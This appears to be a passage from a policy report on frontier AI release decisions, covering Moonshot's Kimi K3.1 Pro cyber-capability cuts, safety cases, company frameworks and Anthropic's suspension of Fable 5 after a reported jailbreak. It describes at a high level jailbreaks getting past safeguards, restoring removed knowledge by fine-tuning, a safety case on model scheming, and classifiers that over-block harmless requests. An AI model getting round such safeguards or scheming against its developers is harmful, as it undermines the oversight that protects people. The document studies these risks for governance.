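The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an AI Security Institute estimate that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model's weights openly and argues that others will match it in four months anyway. Even if only the harm during those 120 days counts, it comes to $96 million with the invented numbers, more than ten times the cost of the delay.

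Beijing's Moonshot AI faced this choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model became better at finding vulnerabilities as Moonshot expanded its later training. The company attributed this to cybersecurity material in the training data and related tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed the material from both stages for the open version.

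Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on an in-house test built on recently discovered flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version can still do most of what the uncut version could. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the cuts reduced the gain in hacking ability but left most of it in place.

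The formula can handle a partial fix like this if q is the share of harm the fix prevents. If we assume, crudely, that harm is proportional to the number of tasks solved, the cuts prevented about a tenth of it. With q at 0.1 and the other open-weights numbers unchanged, the fix still avoids $36.5 million in harm, so even a weak fix is worth an 18-day delay when nobody can recall the model.

Moonshot offered the model through its own apps and programming interface on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, a date that Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. During those twelve days, the company could still have changed or withdrawn the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the frank account of the cuts but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights appeared. Outsiders could therefore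 check them only once the release was irreversible.

The release of Kimi K3 in July shows a better use of such an interval. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model between its launch on July 16 and the planned publication of its weights by July 27, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published their results on July 23, four days before the deadline. The model did not refuse to help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Four days is very little time to retrain a model, so an interval for testing should also leave time to fix problems the tests find.

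Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This limit is loose because the absolute frontier includes closed models. An open model can be less capable than them and still give the public far more hacking ability than it had before.

The scores suggest this may have happened. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. But on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% against 54.4% for GLM-5.3, another open model, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The article's table also lists 100% for GPT-6 Astra but has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek's model. So whether K3.1 Pro added to the danger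 from open models depends on which test is the better guide.

Users can also work around the cuts. The license permits further training, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a user can restore dangerous knowledge that way or by supplying it in a prompt. Hardware is a more effective obstacle for now. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far too much for a home computer, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

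Attackers do use open models. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who say hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. They also report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba can still repair or withdraw that model, so its exposure is closer to the 18-day case than to the 365-day one.

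### Where the formula fails

The formula represents harm as a series of events that a developer can cut short. That is reasonable for fraud, but not for an event so bad that even one is unacceptable. Early detection of an engineered epidemic, for example, comes too late for its victims. If harmful events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *t* days is 1 − e^(−r × t). If the fault exists and r is 0.1, responding in three days instead of 18 prevents five-sixths of the expected events, but it only reduces the chance of at least one from 83% to 26%.

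Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm also gives an unreliable estimate. If fixing first removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, it avoids $10 million of expected harm, barely more than the $9 million cost of the delay. But nobody can estimate such a small chance to within a factor of ten, so the expected harm avoided could easily be $1 million or $100 million.

Unknown faults are a different problem, because p and q have values only for faults that someone has thought of. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers can use established methods to measure that damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that frontier AI fits this kind of regulation poorly, partly because of "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that people cannot assign meaningful probabilities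 to the possible harms.

Worse tests lower q, which strengthens the formula's case for immediate release. A developer that wants to release immediately could therefore get that result by testing badly. When q is low, the developer should improve the tests or restrict access before choosing to approve with monitoring.

Failures can also be correlated. One jailbreak may work for every customer of a model on the same day, and malware that one user creates can spread to people who never used the model. The safeguard and the monitor may miss the same attacks, especially if the developer built both from the same model, so the most harmful faults may take the longest to detect.

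Multiplying the average duration by the average cost per event understates the expected harm when the costlier faults also last longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all faults last 3 days and cost $10 million per event, while the other half last 33 days and cost $90 million per event. The averages are still 18 days and $50 million, but the expected harm is two-thirds higher than their product implies. In the case with weak tests, the harm avoided rises from $7.2 million to $12 million, and the better choice changes from monitoring to fixing first.

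### A fixed limit in place of a trade-off

These failures are a reason to set a limit on some risks in advance and not exceed it, whatever the benefit. Safety engineers often work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes mitigation as reducing risk until it reaches an acceptable level, and gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. For frontier AI, the paper gives ISO/IEC Guide 51 priority over ISO 31000 because human life is at stake. Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses.

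Under a fixed limit, the decision no longer depends on b, which is the easiest number for a developer to inflate. In the first case in the table, a company that values a day of release at $1 million instead of $0.5 million raises the cost of delay to $18 million, and fixing first then costs more than it saves. A limit also lets people make the trade-off once, before they are under pressure from a launch date and a competitor's announcement. Someone still has to estimate whether the residual risk is below the limit, though, with the same poor knowledge of p and r.

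The main objection is that delay also harms people, including those who defend against attacks. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. If a model would help a hospital find a flaw before criminals do, each day of delay leaves the flaw open longer. The criminals may not have to wait, since open models follow closed ones within months. If defenders have a head start of about 120 days, an 18-day delay uses up 15% of it, and a developer that waits for certainty could use it all.

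This objection is strong when defenders can use an ability that attackers will soon get elsewhere. It is weaker for help with biological weapons, because hospitals cannot protect people from a new disease as quickly as a company can install a software update. Even in cybersecurity, a developer can give trusted defenders the model first, which preserves most of their head start without exposing everyone else.

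Regulators may also delay for bad reasons. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that expects outsiders to judge its decisions once the results are known. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information. An AI company's safety officer could feel the same pressure, since people can see the victims of a bad release but not the people an earlier release would have helped. A delay should therefore have a stated purpose, such as retraining the model or finishing a test, and should end when that work is done.

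Competition adds a drawback to delay that is hard to include in b. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Amodei was writing about the overall pace of development, so his argument applies less strongly to a short delay to fix a known fault. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. An 18-day delay would use up about a fifth of that lead, though repeated delays would add up.

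A sensible compromise is to apply a fixed limit to catastrophic or irreversible harms and use the formula for all other faults. The developer should write down the limit before seeing the test results.

### When the developer does not bear the harm

The formula adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them. The developer collects the fees, the users get the work done, and the victim of an attack may never have used the model. Suppose the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm and to collect half of the benefit. In the first case in the table, it would compare $1.44 million of avoided harm with $4.5 million of lost revenue and release at once, although society would be better off if it waited.

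*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies how regulators can correct such incentives. It models a product that is either good or bad for society, though nobody knows which at the start. Evidence arrives as a noisy signal that tends upward if the product is good and downward if it is bad. Tests before release cost money but harm nobody. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different rate, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market.

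An ideal planner in this model acts on the current probability that the product is good. It keeps testing while that probability is in a middle range, abandons the product if the probability falls too low, and releases it if the probability rises high enough. After release, the planner withdraws the product if the probability drops to a withdrawal threshold, which is no higher than the release threshold. A regulator can therefore leave an AI model on the market that it would not approve today on the same evidence, without being inconsistent.

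The firm in the model behaves quite differently. It earns the same revenue whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip the tests, release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this:

- **Liability** charges the firm for each day that a bad product stays on the market. If the firm already captures the whole benefit of a good product, charging it for the full harm leads it to make the ideal choices. If part of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes it give up too easily, and the charge should be lower than the harm.
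- **Withdrawal** lets a regulator remove the product when the evidence becomes bad enough. The firm then always does some testing, however expensive, because a product that the regulator would remove at once is worth nothing to it. It also persists with testing longer than under a liability charge that leads to withdrawal at the same point, since it keeps more of its revenue.
- **Authorization** combines approval before release with the power to withdraw later. The firm still decides how long to keep testing before it gives up.

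The best mix of approval rules, withdrawal rules and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When that share is small, the regulator should use the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal, and add some liability to keep the firm from testing doubtful products for too long. When the share is large, the firm tends to give up on products too soon, because it pays for all the tests but collects only part of the benefit. The regulator should then drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than the ideal ones.

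The leniency in this result is meant to keep firms from abandoning useful products during testing. AI companies could cite it because their models may benefit many people who never pay for them, but frontier developers release new models every few months and show little sign of giving up too soon. They are under pressure to test too briefly, and a lower bar for approval would make that worse.

The model also relies on assumptions that frontier AI often violates. In the model, everyone sees the test results, but AI companies keep many of theirs private. The model's regulator aims at the public good and knows enough to set the thresholds, although Henry and colleagues acknowledge that real regulators may lack expertise or serve the industry's interests. Harm in the model builds up gradually, so withdrawing the product always prevents some of it. Henry and colleagues also consider harm that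 comes in a single event with a fixed penalty. After such an event, liability no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

In the theoretical model, withdrawal is also complete and free. A hosted AI model can be withdrawn, but this is costly for businesses that have built products on it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study regulation when evidence appears only after an activity has begun and stopping it is costly. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision. Open weights cannot be withdrawn after release, so the threshold for releasing them should be higher than for offering the same model on the developer's own servers.

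## What a safety case must show before approval

A release threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model meets it. Developers increasingly use safety cases to determine this. The hardest question is whether a safety case may count protections that the developer has promised but not yet built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to offer a new model to the public from its own servers. Without safeguards, the model gives useful help with 40% of the dangerous biology requests that testers send it, and the developer's limit is 1%. Its engineers are building a classifier that they expect to block 98% of the requests the model would otherwise help with. That would lower the figure to 0.8%, but the classifier won't be ready for six weeks.

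### From claim to decision

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, in this example that the model helps with no more than 1% of dangerous biology requests. The claim has to be about an outcome. Showing that the developer ran the best available tests is not enough, because the model could have failed them.

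The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and it fails if any of them is false. The developer in the example would have to show that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, that the classifier blocks at least 97.5% of the requests the model would answer, and that attackers cannot easily trick or bypass the classifier.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The classifier has little room for error, since its engineers expect it to stop 98% of requests and it needs to stop 97.5%. If 2% get through, testers need roughly 2,000 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5%. The result holds only for requests like the ones they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts failed attacks by a red team as evidence, but only with an argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

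The scope of a safety case describes the setting in which its argument holds. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

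That illustrative case uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm even if it tries. This argument needs no safeguards, but it fails once a model is capable of causing the harm. The case then depends on safeguards, some of which may not exist yet.

The reviewer who examines the safety case before the decision should also question the developer's own rules. A company that correctly shows its model is below every threshold in its safety framework must still explain why a model below those thresholds is safe.

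### The offshore oil model

Much of this practice comes from industries that had major accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Regulators had previously checked whether operators complied with detailed rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals, and the operator, which knows its own equipment best, has to show how it will meet them.

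The UK's Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015 involve the regulator throughout the life of a platform. The operator of a new production platform sends the regulator its design early enough to take account of any comments. The regulator can only advise at this stage, but changes are still cheap because construction has not started. The operator later submits a safety case and may not operate the platform until the regulator has accepted it. The operator must then review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The regulator must also accept a revised case before the operator makes a material change.

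Offshore operators submit their safety cases months before production starts, so a case can describe equipment that is unfinished or not yet running. But the operator has a legal duty to follow the arrangements in the case, and independent specialists check the safety-critical equipment. The promises in an AI company's safety case are usually neither legally binding nor independently checked.

A review every five years makes sense for a platform that may stand for decades, but a frontier model can be out of date in five months. Buhl and colleagues instead tie the review to changes in the model's abilities, which works better for AI. The early design review would be easier to adopt for AI. A regulator could comment on the training data and planned safeguards before training begins, while the developer can still change both easily.

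### A classifier that does not exist yet

The strictest rule requires every mitigation in the safety case to work before approval. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that established risk management standards require a new risk assessment after the developer has put its mitigations in place. This supports the rule, because nobody can make that assessment for a classifier that hasn't been built. The rule also gives the developer a strong reason to finish the classifier, since it earns nothing from the model until then. If approval came first, the developer might want those engineers for its next product.

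Under the strict rule, the developer in the example must wait at least six weeks to release the model. The wait is longer if the finished classifier blocks only 97% of the requests, because the model would still help with 1.2% of them.

Every safety case depends on some promises, because a company could later turn off a working classifier to save money, and nobody can fix a jailbreak before someone has found it. But promising to keep running a classifier that testers have already attacked is different from promising to build one. The developer can even test its promise to fix jailbreaks by having a tester report one and timing the fix.

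A more lenient rule would let the developer release the model now, with an approval that lapses if the classifier is not working in six weeks. Users would not have to wait for work that is nearly finished, and the developer would still have a reason to finish it. Companies sometimes finish early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method by January 1, 2027 that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on October 6.

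In the example, though, the lapse comes too late. If people send the model 1,000 dangerous biology requests during the six weeks, it helps with about 400 of them, whether or not the developer keeps its promise. By the deadline, many businesses may also depend on the model, and they will press the regulator for an extension.

The lenient rule works better if the developer limits access until the classifier is ready, for example to 200 vetted hospital researchers. The safety case for that group relies on the vetting, which the developer can complete before anyone gets access, rather than on the unfinished classifier. The public release then needs a second safety case, with test results for the finished classifier.

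A third view is that a safety case should only inform the decision, because the decision-maker also has to weigh the benefits. Habli and colleagues treat safety as one ethical principle among several, and want developers to discuss the trade-offs openly with the people affected. In the example, the model might help thousands of scientists develop vaccines. Releasing it without the classifier would still be hard to defend when the danger is a biological weapon, but such benefits could justify release if the potential harm were less serious.

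A safety case should include only mitigations that already work, even when the decision-maker wants to weigh the model's danger against its benefits. The decision-maker needs to know that the model currently helps with 40% of the requests, but a case that counted the planned classifier would put the figure at 0.8%. If the decision-maker then releases the model anyway, the record will show that the model failed its safety case and that someone chose to override that result.

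### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic require

The April 17 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the strict rule. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the residual risk. It adds a safety case if the model reaches a critical capability level, the more serious of its two kinds of threshold. Google releases the model to outside users only after an internal governance body finds the residual risk acceptable. That body considers evidence that the safeguards have already reduced the risk, so a planned classifier would not count.

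Google can skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The governance body must then find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the threshold. This exception is sensible because it assumes the worst about the model and relies on the small number of users to limit the risk.

The misuse rules do not restrict use by Google's own employees. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. But models that could greatly speed up AI research or evade human control need the governance body's approval before any "high-risk" internal use as well as before release. Neither set of rules stops Google from continuing to train a model.

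OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment at the High level and even earlier at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. The developer in the example would know that it needs a working classifier, but not whether 100 tests are enough or 2,000 are needed.

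OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra before it was sure the model needed them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. By September 1 the company had made the model less likely to carry out harmful cyber requests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, and had not yet opened Astra even to a limited group.

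It also planned to monitor Astra for signs that the model had broken through its safeguards. Promising such monitoring commits a developer to a daily expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI's safety review before internal use covers the safeguards as well as the model. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. It trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model's own behavior matters more. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

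Anthropic's current policy is closest to the view that a safety case should only inform the decision. In its risk reports, the company explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports list the mitigations in place and may also describe ones Anthropic plans "to implement shortly". If the company does not carry out such a plan, the policy requires it to track and report any noteworthy change, but not to withdraw the model.

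The model in the example would probably still have to wait. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Its rules for internal use are looser. If Anthropic determines that a model its staff are using poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore not learn of the risk until staff have used the model for weeks.

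| Company | Before outside release | Before internal use | How rivals affect the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A governance body must find the residual risk acceptable; critical levels also need a safety case | The same finding for high-risk uses, but not for misuse thresholds | Weaker safeguards on other public models can make the added risk acceptable |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, from the High level up | A review of the model and its safeguards; at the Critical level, safeguards already during development | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
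| Anthropic | An assessment of risks and benefits; lasting protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons | An internal decision; for some models, a public analysis that may come after use begins | Promises to delay the most capable models depend on what competitors do |

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's commitment has weakened most. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version still committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

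Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not firmly promise a delay if a careless competitor will soon have such a model, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

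Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the company for replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that merely seem reasonable to Anthropic, but preferred an open change to a silent one. Anthropic had already made a quieter change. In 2023 it promised that before reaching one level of its safety standards, it would define the next, including the tests that would warn of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the lower level's protections in May 2025, the detailed warning tests for the higher level were missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the rules through a defined process.

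The protections for Opus 4 were in place on the day of release, although Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic later dropped its promise about future standards, which is a good reason for a safety case to count only mitigations that are already in place.

In 2025, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards in response to rivals. Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful because outsiders can hold the company to its announcement.

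Google has made its rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February that the governance body would have to approve safety cases before general release. In September it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. But the 2026 framework allows Google to consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a competitor's model already answered 40% of dangerous biology requests without a classifier, Google could judge that its own model added little risk and release it before its classifier was ready.

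This reasoning can be correct for a single release but harmful as a general rule. If three companies all have unprotected models on the market, each can truthfully argue that installing a classifier would achieve little because attackers could use the other two, and so all three models stay unprotected. Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its policy that if the careful companies pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose influence over how the technology develops. That is a fair reason not to stop all development alone, but a much weaker reason to skip a classifier that would take six weeks.

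A company can also do more than its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, in effect applying the strict rule voluntarily. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants a law that would apply to competitors too. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the proposal: companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. Companies would then have much less reason to make their safety commitments depend on rivals.

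### Criticism from safety engineers

Specialists in safety engineering object that AI companies use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that a traditional safety case starts when a system is designed and continues until it goes out of service. Research on frontier AI has concentrated on deployment. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they have found nothing wrong.

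Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engineering. People trust aircraft because engineers make careful decisions throughout development. Tests, such as whether a jet engine survives a collision with a bird, are only part of the case. For an AI model, those decisions would include which biology data to leave out of training and whether to use an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

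This criticism also affects the choice between promised and installed mitigations. Safety standards rank measures by how reliable they are likely to be, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices next, and instructions to users last. A classifier is a type of guard, so a developer that plans to add one after training has already passed over inherently safe design, the more reliable option. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that filtering training data, one form of inherently safe design, is difficult and does not remove every kind of unwanted behavior.

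Some AI researchers are skeptical of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt believes that writing them worsens people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing as soon as it had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly, because a proper one requires the developer to collect evidence about risks throughout development and to keep evaluating the system after release.

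The reply is right about how safety cases should work, but even established industries sometimes do them badly. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that only confirms what its writers already believed. Habli and colleagues cite the official review into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted this danger. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Industries adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible. AI companies therefore cannot assume that the method will protect people just because nuclear plants and oil platforms use it.

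*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases can create a false sense of safety, and this can happen even if the developer does everything properly. Engineers designed the method for mature systems, and it is less valuable when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately, and there is no settled way to combine those judgments, so a model might pass on biology, hacking and manipulation and still be too dangerous overall.

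In 2024 AISI wrote that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those available at the time. It recommended writing sketches anyway, because a detailed sketch exposes gaps that a general assurance would hide. Companies must now decide on models far more capable than the ones AISI had in mind. For these models, a safety case with its gaps clearly marked is better than none, if the decision-maker treats the gaps as reasons to limit access.

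### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Researchers from Arcadia Impact, City St George's and SaferAI reviewed it with little help from the company. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises Google DeepMind for publishing the case, which made the review possible.

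The reviewers compared the safety case with the company's framework and the model card, but could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. If it was an exercise, even a serious flaw in it would not show that the release was a mistake. The reviewers recommend that every safety case state its purpose and the decision it supports.

They also could not determine whether the "internal deployment" covered by the case meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case did not make clear whether the "AI model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. They therefore recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and of the environment in which people will use it. A reviewer of the classifier in the earlier example would need the same information to check that no employee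 or business customer could bypass it.

Another recommendation is that the developer state how long the safety case remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. This is especially important for AI because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities whose absence makes a model safe. Google's current framework provides for updates when monitoring after release produces new information.

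The team's working method is worth copying. The members first read the case independently and noted their concerns, so that they would not all follow the same line of thought. They then went through the argument step by step, listing reasons each step might fail. They also worked out their own accounts of how the system could cause harm and built arguments against the case. Formally weighing the evidence helped them think but produced no directly useful results, and they suggest it only if time permits.

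Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They finished in April 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro was first released to the public. Doing the same work within the 30 days that Anthropic gives its outside reviewers would take about four people working full time. A developer that wants such a review to influence its decision has to hire the reviewers and give them the documents well before the planned release date.

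## Redesigning and retesting: Claude Fable 5 and other cases

A test or an outside review can reveal a serious fault, but the model becomes safer only when the developer changes it and checks that the change worked. Developers often do this in a hurry. Customers want the model, competitors are releasing theirs, and in the best-known case of 2026 the developer had already shut its model off in response to a government order.

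### The redesign loop

A careful developer takes seven steps, and chooses a different change if the later tests go badly:

1. Reproduce the finding, to learn what triggers the fault and how often.
2. Judge its severity against what other available models can do.
3. Choose a change, such as retraining, a new filter or a limit on access.
4. Retest the original fault.
5. Test for new faults and lost usefulness.
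6. Have outsiders repeat the tests.
7. Record what changed and what the tests found before and after.

A clean retest is hard to interpret without a failure rate from before the change. If a jailbreak worked in 10% of attempts before the change, it would fail in all 20 attempts of a retest about 12% of the time (0.9^20) even if the change had no effect.

A developer can also fix the example that revealed a fault without fixing the fault itself. A classifier trained on one jailbreak may miss a reworded version of it, so the retest should include attacks that the team kept out of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its change log. Six days after publishing the card on September 3, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across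 settings".

Even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people, because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a model 10 million coding requests a day and 100 of them use a certain jailbreak. A new classifier stops 99 of the 100 but also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, which is about 50,000 a day, or roughly 500 for each attack it stops. Blocking that many harmless requests is reasonable if a successful attack could shut down a hospital, but it makes no sense if the attacker could get the same help from a free model.

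### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic went through most of this loop in June 2026, when Fable 5 was already on the market. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
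| June 12 to 30 | Anthropic trains a new classifier, and CAISI tests the old and new safeguards |
| June 26 | The government clears Mythos 5 for a limited set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Some websites put one of these events on June 18, but nothing in Anthropic's timeline happened that day.

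The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

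The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. The danger seemed greater because Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible further concern, that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but the claim rests on anonymous sources. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

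Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic then compared the reported results with what other models could do. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation.

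Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards blocked such ordinary work because it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within the margin, which were for routine defensive work.

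The comparison is good evidence about what the Amazon report contained, but weaker evidence about how much a skilled attacker could have achieved with the same technique, which is closer to what the government feared. A stronger test would give experienced attackers the technique for a week or two, then compare their best results with what they can get from weaker models. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

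### The new classifier and the return of Mythos 5

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behavior. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user.

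Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. It has promised to keep refining the classifier.

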